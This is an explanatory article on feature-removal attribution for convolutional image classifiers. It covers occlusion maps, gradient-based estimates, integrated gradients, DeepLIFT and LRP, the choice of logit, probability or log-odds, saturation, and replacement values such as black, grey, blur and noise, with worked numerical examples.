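# Measuring how much a convolutional network's prediction score changes when a feature is removed

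## What a score drop is and why non-linear processing complicates it

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most often used for images. It puts a picture's pixel values through a long series of simple arithmetic operations and produces a score for each class it can recognise, such as "dog", "cat" or "car". The class with the highest score is the prediction. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights in these operations by adjusting them on labelled pictures until most predictions are right. A network can therefore be very accurate while its builders have little idea which parts of a picture its predictions depend on.

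An obvious way to measure how much part of a picture contributes to a network's score for "dog" is to remove that part, run the network again and see how far the score falls. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 existing explanation methods that rely on removal in some form. They trace the reasoning to Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance. Calculating the drop takes one subtraction, but getting a meaningful number is harder, largely because some of the network's operations are non-linear, so the effect of one part of a picture depends on which other parts are there.

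### From pixels to a score

Course notes from Stanford describe a minimal sequence of layers for a colour image of 32×32 pixels: input, convolution, ReLU, pooling and a final layer that produces the class scores. The convolution uses filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, called the bias. The resulting grid of numbers, one per position, is the filter's channel, or feature map. Twelve filters on this image could produce twelve channels of 32×32 numbers.

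The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Pooling shrinks the channels. *A Domain Decomposition-Based CNN-DNN Architecture for Model Parallel Training* (2023) defines a pooling layer as one that replaces the values in a small neighbourhood with a summary, which is the largest value in max pooling and the mean in average pooling. Later convolutions run on the output of earlier ones, so a filter deep in the network combines patterns instead of raw pixels.

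Many networks use global average pooling near the end, a method *Network In Network* (2013) proposed. The network averages each channel over all its positions, which keeps how strongly a pattern occurs in the picture but discards where it occurs. *Network In Network* feeds these averages straight into the last step, the softmax, while other networks first take a weighted sum of them for each class. Either way, the result is one logit per class, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax then "rescales a vector of unnormalized scores or logits" into probabilities, as *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) puts it. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

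Real networks repeat the early steps many times. Even the small network in *Handwritten Bangla Character Recognition Using The State-of-Art Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) has six convolutions, each with a ReLU, and two rounds of max pooling before a global average over a 6×6 grid. Its layers have between 128 and 512 channels.

### The drop, and the case where it is simple

Write f(x) for the score of the class of interest on image x. The score drop of a feature is then

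score drop = f(x) − f(x without the feature).

A score drop is the network's score with a feature minus its score without that feature. The feature can be a pixel, a patch, an object part such as a head, or a channel inside the network. A positive drop means the feature was raising the score, and a negative drop means it was lowering it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition and removes a feature by setting its value to zero.

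The score could be the logit or the probability, and the choice can greatly change the measured drop. Suppose there are only two classes, and removing a patch lowers the logit for "dog" from 6 to 4 while the other class's logit stays the same. If the other logit is 0, the probability of "dog" falls from 99.8% to 98.2%. If it is 4, the probability falls from 88% to 50%. The softmax probability of "dog" depends on both logits, so the worked example below uses logits instead.

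Now suppose that the model were linear, so that its score was a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs: f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Removing feature i means changing its value from xᵢ to some reference value rᵢ. Every other term appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels, which leaves

score drop = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

In a linear model, the score drop from removing a feature is its weight times the change in its value, whatever else is in the input. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. If the investor puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, removing the first lowers the capital by $105,000, removing the second lowers it by $10,000, and removing both lowers it by the sum, $115,000. (The paper misprints the $10,000 as $1,000, but its total is $115,000.) The second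 investment has the larger weight but the smaller drop, so a drop is not the same as a sensitivity.

Convolution, average pooling and the final weighted sum are all linear in this sense. A network made only of them would reduce to one weighted sum of pixels, and a single list of drops would describe its logits completely.

The ReLU spoils this, and a row of ten pixels is enough to show how. Lecture slides from the MIT Open Learning Library slide the filter (−1, 1, −1) along the row 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The outputs are −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0, and after the ReLU only the single 1 survives, at the bright pixel that has dark neighbours on both sides. Take the sum of the eight outputs as a stand-in for the score. Before the ReLU the sum is −4, and setting any one of the four bright pixels to 0 raises it by exactly 1. After the ReLU the sum is 1, and the four pixels part company:

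- Removing the isolated pixel lowers the sum to 0, a drop of 1.
- Removing the middle pixel of the run of three raises the sum to 3, because its two neighbours are now isolated as well. The drop is −2.
- Removing a pixel at either end of the run changes nothing.

All four pixels have the same brightness and the filter has the same weights everywhere. Only the neighbours differ.

Max pooling breaks the linear rule too. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) includes an exercise to prove that convolution alone cannot implement max pooling. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the outputs for (1,1) and (0,0) must add up to the same total as the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1). For the maximum, the two totals are 1 and 2. A companion exercise is to express max(a, b) using ReLUs. One solution is b + ReLU(a − b), so the two operations are closely related.

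### Two heads and a body

Consider a photograph of two dogs. It has three features, all of them object parts: the first dog's head A, the second dog's head B and the first dog's body C. Each is either present (1) or absent (0), and the logit for "dog" is

4·max(A, B) + 2·ReLU(A + C − 1).

A real network could contain both terms. The first arises if one channel responds to dogs' heads and a max-pooling window covers both heads. The second is the output of a later filter that adds the signals for the first dog's head and body, with a bias of −1, so it is zero unless both are present. The 4 and 2 are final weights. There are eight values of v(S), the logit when only the features in the set S are present.

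| Features present | 4·max(A, B) | 2·ReLU(A + C − 1) | Logit v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B, C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The full image has a logit of 6. Removing A lowers it to 4, a drop of 2. Removing B leaves it at 6, a drop of 0. Removing C lowers it to 4, a drop of 2. Removing both dogs' heads, A and B, lowers the logit to 0, a drop of 6, even though their individual drops add up to only 2. So we can't conclude from B's drop of 0 that the second dog's head is irrelevant.

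The maximum causes most of that gap. Removing one head leaves max(A, B) at 1 as long as the other is present, so the score loses the 4 points only when both are gone. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show this kind of redundancy in a network with two inputs, both set to 1, whose output has already levelled off. Setting either input to 0 does not change the output. They call this saturation and note that the gradient, the slope of the output as an input changes slightly, is also zero there.

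The drops of 2 come from the ReLU term. Head A and body C add 2 points together and nothing separately, so removing either one loses both points. This is synergy, and it makes the single drops overcount. The drops for A and C add up to 4, but removing both lowers the score by only 2, because B keeps the first term unchanged. Max-like and min-like interactions of this sort are common enough that *Explaining Explanations* (2020) includes both among its five test cases for methods that detect interactions.

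The drop for A also depends on the starting image. It is 2 in the full image, 0 in an image with only the two heads, 6 in an image of the first dog alone, and 4 in an image of head A alone. All four values are correct. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that, in general, the drop from covering a patch includes the separate effects of its pixels and every interaction that involves any of them. In the full image, the drop for A is 4 points from A itself, minus 4 for its overlap with B, plus 2 for its combination with C.

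The problem is apparently not limited to this formula. Ancona and colleagues prove that single-feature drops add up correctly for every possible set of features only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Otherwise, one number per feature is not enough to give the drop for every set. The table, for example, has seven values besides the empty one, and three drops cannot encode them. They also tested image and text networks by drawing random sets of inputs, adding up the single drops and comparing the total with the drop from removing the whole set at once. The correlation weakened as the sets grew, except in a very shallow network for film reviews, which was close to linear and kept a high correlation at almost every set size.

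### What the subtraction leaves open

The toy example avoids two difficulties by assuming that setting A to 0 means the head is absent and that the formula is reliable for all eight combinations. Neither assumption is safe for a photograph.

An image has no pixel value that means "nothing here". Covering a dog's head with black produces a picture of a dog with a black patch. One could instead fill the region with grey, the mean colour, or plausible grass, but each choice defines a different comparison and so a different drop. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use all zeros, the background value in those images. Most photographs have no such natural choice. This problem would remain even if the network were perfect, because it concerns what absence means in an image.

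The network's output on the altered image may also be unreliable. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so a dog with a flat grey square for a head is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in its training data. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that these networks are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square may add new features. They also found that the square's colour affected the measured importance. Part of the drop is then a response to the square, an error that later work calls missingness bias. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, show a more extreme case, in which the altered image has no meaningful visual difference from the original but the output changes dramatically.

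Features would still interact even if both problems were solved. If an editor could delete head B from the photograph flawlessly and the network handled the result correctly, the drop for B would still be 0 and the drop for both heads would still be 6. Someone has to decide which of these drops to report or how to combine them. Shapley values, for instance, average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. Listing the drop for every combination is rarely practical, because while three features have only 8 combinations, fifty patches have about 10¹⁵.

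A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others. Filling in the removed region better will not reveal that B is a spare, and no averaging scheme will correct scores that the network produced on images it cannot handle.

### The score is not the label

A score drop measures a change in one network's output. It doesn't show that the first dog's head is what makes this a photograph of a dog. In the example, removing A lowers the logit by 2, but the picture still contains a dog and its correct label is unchanged.

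*AttributionLab* (2023) stresses that a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset need not have learned the process that produces the labels, since other rules may fit the same data. Samek and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a model may pick up image-quality artefacts unrelated to the disease. Removing such an artefact would produce a large drop, which would correctly measure the model's reliance on the artefact but not the artefact's relevance to the disease.

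Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used linear models, which avoid the complications of non-linear processing, to compare two kinds of attribution (a list that gives each feature a number for its importance). They trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. An attribution that follows the model gives body mass index zero. An attribution that follows the correlations in the data gives it some of the credit, because it varies with waist size and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues think that either can be right, depending on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares far more about the biology than about one particular model. The score drop suits the applicant's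 purpose because it measures the model's response. But, as they also mention, changing one feature while holding the others fixed can produce "impossible data points"; in a photograph, this could mean a body with a grey square in place of its head.

A drop in accuracy is also different from a drop in score. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021) rates a type of feature, such as texture or shape, by how much recognition accuracy over a set of images falls when that feature is removed or, since complete removal is difficult, weakened. This is a reasonable way to study which features a network generally relies on, but accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes. If removing head A lowers the logit for "dog" from 6 to 4, accuracy stays the same as long as every other class scores below 4.

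## Measuring the drop directly or estimating it from gradients

One way to find a score drop is to cover part of the image, run the network again and subtract the new score from the original. Another is to estimate the drop from the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Covering takes a separate run of the network for every feature, while a single backward pass gives the slopes for all pixels. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a feature is a large one, so the estimate can be far off.

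### Sliding a patch across the image

The standard way of measuring drops directly is occlusion, which comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a network really locates the object in a photograph or just uses the surroundings. The procedure, in the form common today, is:

1. Run the network on the full image and record the score for the class of interest.
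2. Cover a square patch in the top left corner, for example with grey.
3. Run the network again and subtract the new score from the original one.
4. Move the patch by a fixed number of pixels (the stride) and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.
5. Where patches overlap, give each pixel the average drop of all the patches that covered it.

The result is a heat map of drops. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the class probability against the position of the square, without the averaging in step 5. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does average, moving a 5×5 window one pixel at a time and giving each pixel the mean drop in the correct class's probability.

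In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also recorded the activity of the channel in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the full image. In a photograph of a car, that channel responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response to a feature therefore does not guarantee that covering it will cause a large drop in the probability.

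Averaging over patches makes the map smoother, but it also spreads each drop over pixels that didn't cause it. Suppose that only one pixel in a row matters and that covering it lowers the score by 1. A window three pixels wide, moved one pixel at a time, covers that pixel at three positions. The average drop over the windows covering each pixel is 1 for that pixel, 2/3 for its two neighbours and 1/3 for the next two, although covering any of those four alone would change nothing. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025), which looks for leaked secrets in signals rather than objects in images, describes a similar smoothing effect from wide windows as undesirable.

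Measuring the drop directly takes one run of the network for each position of the patch, plus one for the full image. If the image is W pixels wide, the patch k and the stride s, there are (W − k)/s + 1 positions across, and as many down if the image is square. Samek and colleagues used 32×32 patches with a stride of 16. On a 224×224 image, without padding at the edges, that gives 13×13 = 169 positions. A stride of 1 would give 193×193 = 37,249. Fleuret notes in *Visualizing the processing in the input* that there would ideally be one position per pixel, which here means 50,176 positions.

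Samek and colleagues' settings produced 2.4 maps per second on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. At the same speed per run, a map with a stride of 1 would take about a minute and a half, which is tolerable for one photograph but not for a large dataset. Some variants are much slower. Ancona and colleagues mention that prediction difference analysis, which tries many replacements for each patch, can take hours for a single image. Placing patches side by side saves time. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) gives 5×5 and 10×10 pixels as typical sizes and notes that larger patches save time in proportion to their area but produce a coarser map. Patches of 10×10 pixels need about a hundredth as many runs as single pixels do.

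One large practical advantage of occlusion is that it needs only the network's outputs. Samek and colleagues note that it works even on a company's model that outsiders can reach only through a web service.

### The size and shape of the patch

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried six patch sizes on a photograph of a cat and a dog: 10×10, 15×15, 25×25, 35×35, 45×45 and 90×90 pixels. They measured the drop in the "tiger cat" score and judged 35×35 to be a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This judgement concerns how the map looks, so it doesn't show that a 35-pixel patch gives more accurate drops than a 10-pixel one. A cat that filled more of the frame might well need a larger patch.

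Each patch size measures a different drop. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. This is probably because of redundancy, since if a small square hides part of an ear, the rest of the ear may still be enough for the network. In the earlier example of two dogs, covering only the second head gives a drop of 0, but covering both heads gives a drop of 6. A larger patch captures the combined effect of its pixels, but we can't tell from the drop which of them were responsible.

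Instead of a square, one can cover a segment, a region that follows the edges in the image. A good segment covers a whole head, for example, where a square may cover half of it and some grass. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7×7 grid with about 49 segments from SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. They tested three convolutional networks on 1,000 photographs. To score an attribution map, they gradually covered the image twice, starting with the lowest-ranked pixels and then with the highest-ranked, and took the difference between the two average class scores. When they used the plain average drop as the attribution, the grid scored 14.9% and the segments 17.1%. Segments also did better with the other four formulas they tried.

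Removing one segment at a time took at most 50 runs per image. Pihlgren and Främling got much better scores by removing random combinations of segments, about 26% against 13%, but this took 4,000 or 8,000 runs. Using random combinations averages a segment's effect over many partly covered images, whereas removing one segment measures how much the prediction score drops from its value on the full image.

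Segments vary in size, so a patch of sky may have a larger total drop than an eye just because it contains far more pixels. Dividing the drop by the segment's area corrects for this if the aim is to find the most important pixels, but the undivided drop is the right measure of how much the score would change if the whole sky were removed.

### Probability, logit or log-odds

Whatever the shape of the patch, someone also has to decide which score to subtract. Consider a network with two features, a and b, each present (1) or absent (0), whose logit is

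z = 3a + 3b − 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the other class's logit is always 0. The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the scores are:

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 0.993 |
| only one of them | 2 | 0.881 |
| neither | −1 | 0.269 |

Removing a from the full image lowers the logit by 3 but the probability only from 0.993 to 0.881, a drop of 0.113 when computed from unrounded values. If b is already absent, removing a still lowers the logit by 3 but lowers the probability by 0.612. Removing both features lowers the logit by 6, the sum of the drops from removing each alone. It lowers the probability by 0.724, more than three times the corresponding sum. So the two features interact on the probability scale but not on the logit scale.

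The sigmoid causes this difference because it flattens out near 0 and 1. An occlusion map of probabilities can therefore look almost blank for an easy photograph and show large drops for a difficult one, even if the logit drops are the same size.

A class's softmax probability can also fall because another class's logit rose. For example, a network with only two classes might give "dog" a logit of 6 and "ball" a logit of 4. If covering part of the picture raises "ball" to 8 and leaves "dog" at 6, the probability of "dog" falls from 88% to 12%, although its logit hasn't changed. This may have happened to a lesser degree with Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a pomeranian. When the square covered the dog's face but not its ball, the network's top class became "tennis ball". Their map gives only probabilities, so one can't tell how much of the drop came from weaker evidence for the dog and how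 much from stronger evidence for the ball. Similar maps in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) showed that a network confused an Afghan hound with an ice lolly.

Using the logit of one class as the score leaves out the other classes, but the logit can drop without any change in the predicted probabilities, because adding the same amount to every class's logit has no effect on the softmax. For example, if covering a patch lowers all the logits by 2, the measured drop for the class of interest is 2 even though every probability stays the same.

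Log-odds avoid both this problem and the ceiling at 1. The log-odds of a class are ln(p/(1 − p)), which in terms of logits is the class's own logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all the other classes. The drop in log-odds therefore has two parts:

drop in log-odds = drop in the class's own logit + rise in the rivals' combined term.

For the dog and the ball, it is 0 + 4 = 4. For the network with features a and b, the rival's logit never changes, so the log-odds equal the logit.

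*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* measures the drop in probability, as Zeiler and Fergus did, while *Bridging Human and Model Attention* uses logits. Probability is the natural choice for measuring how confident the network would still be without the feature. For comparing the contributions of several features, logits or log-odds are usually better, because a feature's drop then doesn't shrink when the predicted probability was already close to 1. Of the two, log-odds are preferable when covering a feature could make another class more likely.

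### Using the slope at the image

Gradient methods try to avoid the repeated runs. Write gᵢ for the derivative of the score with respect to feature i at the image x. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score of a slightly different image x′ by a straight-line formula:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + g₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + gₙ(x′ₙ − xₙ).

If only feature i changes, from xᵢ to a replacement value rᵢ, the other terms vanish and

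estimated drop = gᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

When the replacement value is zero, this estimate is the gradient times the input. The estimate for a patch is the sum of the estimates for its pixels. Saliency maps, an older method, show only the gradient, so they measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel but don't account for how much the pixel's value would change. The larger weight on the second investment in the earlier example is also a measure of sensitivity.

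Ancona and colleagues show that the true drop equals the change in the feature multiplied by the average slope of the score with respect to that feature, as the feature alone goes from its replacement value to its actual value. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Gradient times input uses the slope at the actual value instead of the average, so it equals the true drop only if the two slopes are equal.

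The two methods always agree if the score is linear in the removed feature while the others stay fixed, which still allows some interactions between features. For example, take f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 1, and gradient times input for x₁ is also 1. The score of a network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the same input remains the maximum in each pooling window during the removal. This may be true when removing a faint pixel, but it is very unlikely when removing a whole patch in a deep network.

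On the probability scale, a gradient estimate can be far too small, as it is for the two-feature network. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is only 0.0066 at p = 0.993. The logit's slope in a is 3, so gradient times input predicts a drop of 0.020. The real drop is 0.113, more than five times as large. Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature, raises the prediction to 0.049, still less than half the real drop.

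Gradient times input can also overestimate the drop. In the two-dog example, the first term of the logit was 4·max(A, B). Suppose head A gives a signal of 1 and head B gives 0.9. Only the larger signal affects the maximum, so gradient times input predicts a drop of 4 from removing A. But when A is removed, B becomes the maximum and the term falls from 4 to 3.6, a drop of only 0.4.

In deep networks, noise in the gradient adds to these errors. Samek and colleagues ran VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and plotted the score for "barbell" alongside its gradient. The gradient changed much more quickly than the score. They also cite a result that the number of jumps in a ReLU network's gradient can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with depth. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Sarpong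 and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average, if the gradients keep their plus and minus signs, is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, so it is steadier but still measures a slope.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the image with an average. One chooses a starting image r, often all black, and moves in a straight line from r to x. The attribution for feature i is

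IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × the average of gᵢ along the line.

A program approximates the average from a limited number of points, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass.

The integrated gradients formula is almost the same as the exact formula for the drop, but it averages the slope along a different path. The exact formula changes only feature i and keeps the other features at their full values, while integrated gradients changes all the features together. The two averages can differ because the slope for one feature can depend on the values of the others.

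Moving all the features together makthe attributions add up to the total change in the score, f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. At each point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − rᵢ)gᵢ over all features, and integrating that rate from start to finish gives the total change. Completeness also provides a check, because a sum far from f(x) − f(r) means the program needs more points.

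Integrated gradients equals the true drop for every feature if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. These functions can be nonlinear. The slope for feature i depends only on feature i, so its average is the same whether or not other features change along the path. Integrated gradients also equals the drop in any network, apart from numerical error, if the starting image is the original with only feature i removed. No other feature changes along that path, and the attributions must sum to the difference in score (completeness), so feature i receives the whole difference. But this requires a new starting image for every feature, which loses the computational savings that were the reason for using gradients.

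When features interact, the gradient estimate from the usual single starting image differs from the measured drop. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that starting from (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, while starting from (1, 0) gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The value of 1 is the drop from removing x₂. Each 1/2 is a feature's share of the joint effect, not the drop from removing that feature.

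In the two-feature network, the probability goes from 0.269 with both features absent to 0.993 with both present, a rise of 0.724. The features are interchangeable, so each gets half, or 0.362. That is more than three times the actual drop of 0.113 from removing one feature.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also work backwards from the score to the pixels, but they handle the non-linear steps differently. Ancona and colleagues show that the standard versions of both are equivalent to an ordinary backward pass that replaces the slope at each non-linearity with a different number.

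DeepLIFT's main rule, Rescale, divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input, with both changes measured from a reference image. In the sigmoid example, with both features absent as the reference, the output changes by 0.724 and the input by 6. The ratio is 0.121, and multiplying it by the weight of 3 gives 0.362, the same as integrated gradients. The two methods agree here because there is only one non-linear step. In a deep network, DeepLIFT is an approximation that needs only one pass for the reference and one forward and backward pass for the image.

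LRP passes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to how much each one contributed to its weighted sum. The ε version, which adds a small number ε to avoid dividing by zero, replaces the slope with the neuron's output divided by its input. In a ReLU, that ratio is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, the same as the slope. So in a ReLU network, ε-LRP gives the same result as gradient times input and equals the true drop under the same conditions.

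ε-LRP's attributions depend heavily on the choice of non-linearity. Applied to the probability in the sigmoid example, ε-LRP would divide 0.993 by 5 and multiply by 3, giving each feature 0.596. The two features together would get 1.19, more than the probability itself, and the bias would get −0.20 to bring the total back to 0.993. Ancona and colleagues also found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids. LRP users normally start from the logit, and many use other rules in the lower layers of a convolutional network, such as one that favours positive contributions. With those rules, LRP no longer reproduces gradient times input.

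There is a case in which all these methods agree. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles the score, and the slope is the same all the way along the line from a black image. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP then give identical numbers with zero as the reference. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats Ancona and colleagues' result for three of them. (Sarpong and Commey state that gradient times input is complete only for linear models, but these networks are an exception.)

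The four methods can agree with each other and still get the drop wrong. For example, the function 4·max(A, B) needs no biases, and when A is 1 and B is 0.9, all four methods give head A the full 4 points. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.4, from 4 to 3.6. Several gradient methods may produce the same map simply because they are doing the same calculation.

### Saturation

The probability in the two-feature example is close to its maximum of 1, so it hardly responds to small changes. Fading feature a by a tenth lowers the probability by 0.002, while fading out the last tenth, after the rest has gone, lowers it by 0.028. This effect, called saturation, is why the slope at the full image gives such a low estimate.

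The numbers for feature a measure different things:

| Calculation | Logit | Probability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.020 | The effect of fading a slightly, scaled up to a full removal |
| Remove a, keep b | 3 | 0.113 | The score drop from the full image |
| Integrated gradients, starting with neither | 3 | 0.362 | The share of a when both features appear together |
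| Add a when b is absent | 3 | 0.612 | The effect of a on its own |
| Remove both | 6 | 0.724 | The joint drop of a and b |

Removing feature a lowers the score by 0.113, and that is the number to report when the question is what the network would do without a. Attributing 0.362 to a is a sensible way to divide up the total, but it is wrong as a prediction of the drop from removing it.

Switching to logits removes the saturation caused by the softmax, but not saturation inside the network. Shrikumar and colleagues' saturated network, discussed earlier, behaves like min(1, a + b). The slope for each input is zero, and so is the drop from removing either input alone, so direct removal misses both inputs just as the plain gradient does. Integrated gradients detects them because it averages the gradient along the path from zero, which gives each input 1/2.

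However, that averaging depends on images partway between black and the photograph. Sarpong and Commey point out that the early part of the line can consist of out-of-distribution inputs, where training did not constrain the gradients. The attributions still add up correctly, but some may be unreliable.

### How close the estimates come in practice

Selvaraju and colleagues compared several gradient-based maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL dataset. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients through the ReLUs, had a correlation of 0.168 with the occlusion maps. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the channels of a convolutional layer, reached 0.254, and a combination of the two methods reached 0.261.

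They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the alternatives. The figures support that ranking, but even the highest correlation, 0.261, is weak. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, which depend on the patch size, and from large areas of background where the order of the pixels hardly matters. It would still be a mistake to treat any of these maps as a faster substitute for an occlusion map.

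Which estimate is better also depends on how much is removed. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order given by each method, using a small convolutional network with sigmoids. The order from single-pixel drops changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their tests on random sets of pixels also suggest that single-pixel drops are best for finding the few most important pixels, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are preferable for larger sets in which the pixels interact. On Inception V3, a much deeper network for photographs, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

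Samek and colleagues deleted pixels from photographs in a similar way, filling the gaps by simple inpainting. Integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in the score on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and then the curve levelled off. In a picture of a Swiss mountain dog, deleting 10% of the pixels removed most of the score but left the dog looking almost intact. The deleted pixels were the ones to which the network was most sensitive, but they didn't cover the whole pattern that makes up the dog. Occlusion and LRP lowered the score more steadily. On VGG-16, LRP produced 204 maps per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

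Recent comparisons have not produced a clear winner. In *NeurFlow* (2025), integrated gradients gave consistently higher correlations than saliency, LRP, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, but the method scores connections between neurons instead of the importance of pixels, so the result bears less directly on score drops. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), SmoothGrad did better than integrated gradients from a black image on two pixel-deletion measures, where lower is better. SmoothGrad scored 6.05 and 5.17, DeepLIFT 5.97 and 5.29, integrated gradients 6.27 and 5.83, and the plain gradient 6.33 and 5.91. The error ranges for the last two methods overlapped.

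Deletion tests of this kind check the order of the pixels, not the size of the drops. A method that underestimated every drop by a factor of five would still get a perfect result if it ranked the pixels correctly. Gradient estimates can therefore help in choosing which regions to examine, but measuring how far the score falls without a region still requires covering it and running the network again.

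## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

A convolution needs a number at every position, so removing a patch of an image always means writing other numbers there. Those numbers represent a colour even if they are all zero. Software usually subtracts the average colour of the training photographs from a picture before the network processes it, so zeros written after that step represent mid-grey, while zeros written before it represent black.

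Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko studied this problem in 2008 for classifiers in general. They proposed three ways to get a prediction without a feature, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) review in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*:

- Label the feature as unknown. Only a few kinds of classifier allow this.
- Train the classifier again without the feature. For a deep network this would take a new training run for every patch, and the result would describe a different network from the one in question.
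- Simulate the absence by averaging the prediction over the values the feature could have had.

Averaging is the only practical method for images, and it requires deciding which values the feature could have had. The crudest choice is a plain grey patch, which amounts to averaging over a single value.

### Black, grey, blur and noise

Replacing a region with a black patch measures how much the score would drop if the region were black. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But black may itself be evidence for some class, and a black patch can produce almost no drop when it covers a dog's black nose, even if the network relies on the nose, because the pixels barely change. In the linear model described earlier, the drop was wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is zero whenever the pixel already has the replacement value, however large its weight.

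The mean colour of the training images is less extreme, but it has the same problem with grey objects, whose pixels it barely changes. It also leaves an object's outline visible if the mask follows it. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and filled the gap in several ways. A standard network classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. With the bird greyed out, it still classified 13.3% correctly, although there were hundreds of possible classes.

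A grey fill can also lower the score for the wrong reason. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's pictures, the probability of "freight car" was 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered it to 0.391, which seems reasonable. But when they greyed out pieces of the background and left the car in view, it fell to 0.003. Most of the second drop probably happened because the picture looked strange.

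Blurring keeps the colours and rough shapes of a region and removes the fine detail, so the drop measures how much the score depends on that detail. If the aim is to remove an object, blurring leaves too much of it behind, and the drop will often be too small. The network recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring, twice as many as after greying out. Agarwal and Nguyen also blurred 2,000 entire photographs and found that the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

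Random noise had the strongest effect: the network recognised only 4.4% of the birds. Noise is full of sharp edges unlike those in photographs, which could have disrupted the network and lowered the figure beyond the effect of removing the bird. The result therefore doesn't prove that noise is the best way to remove a bird.

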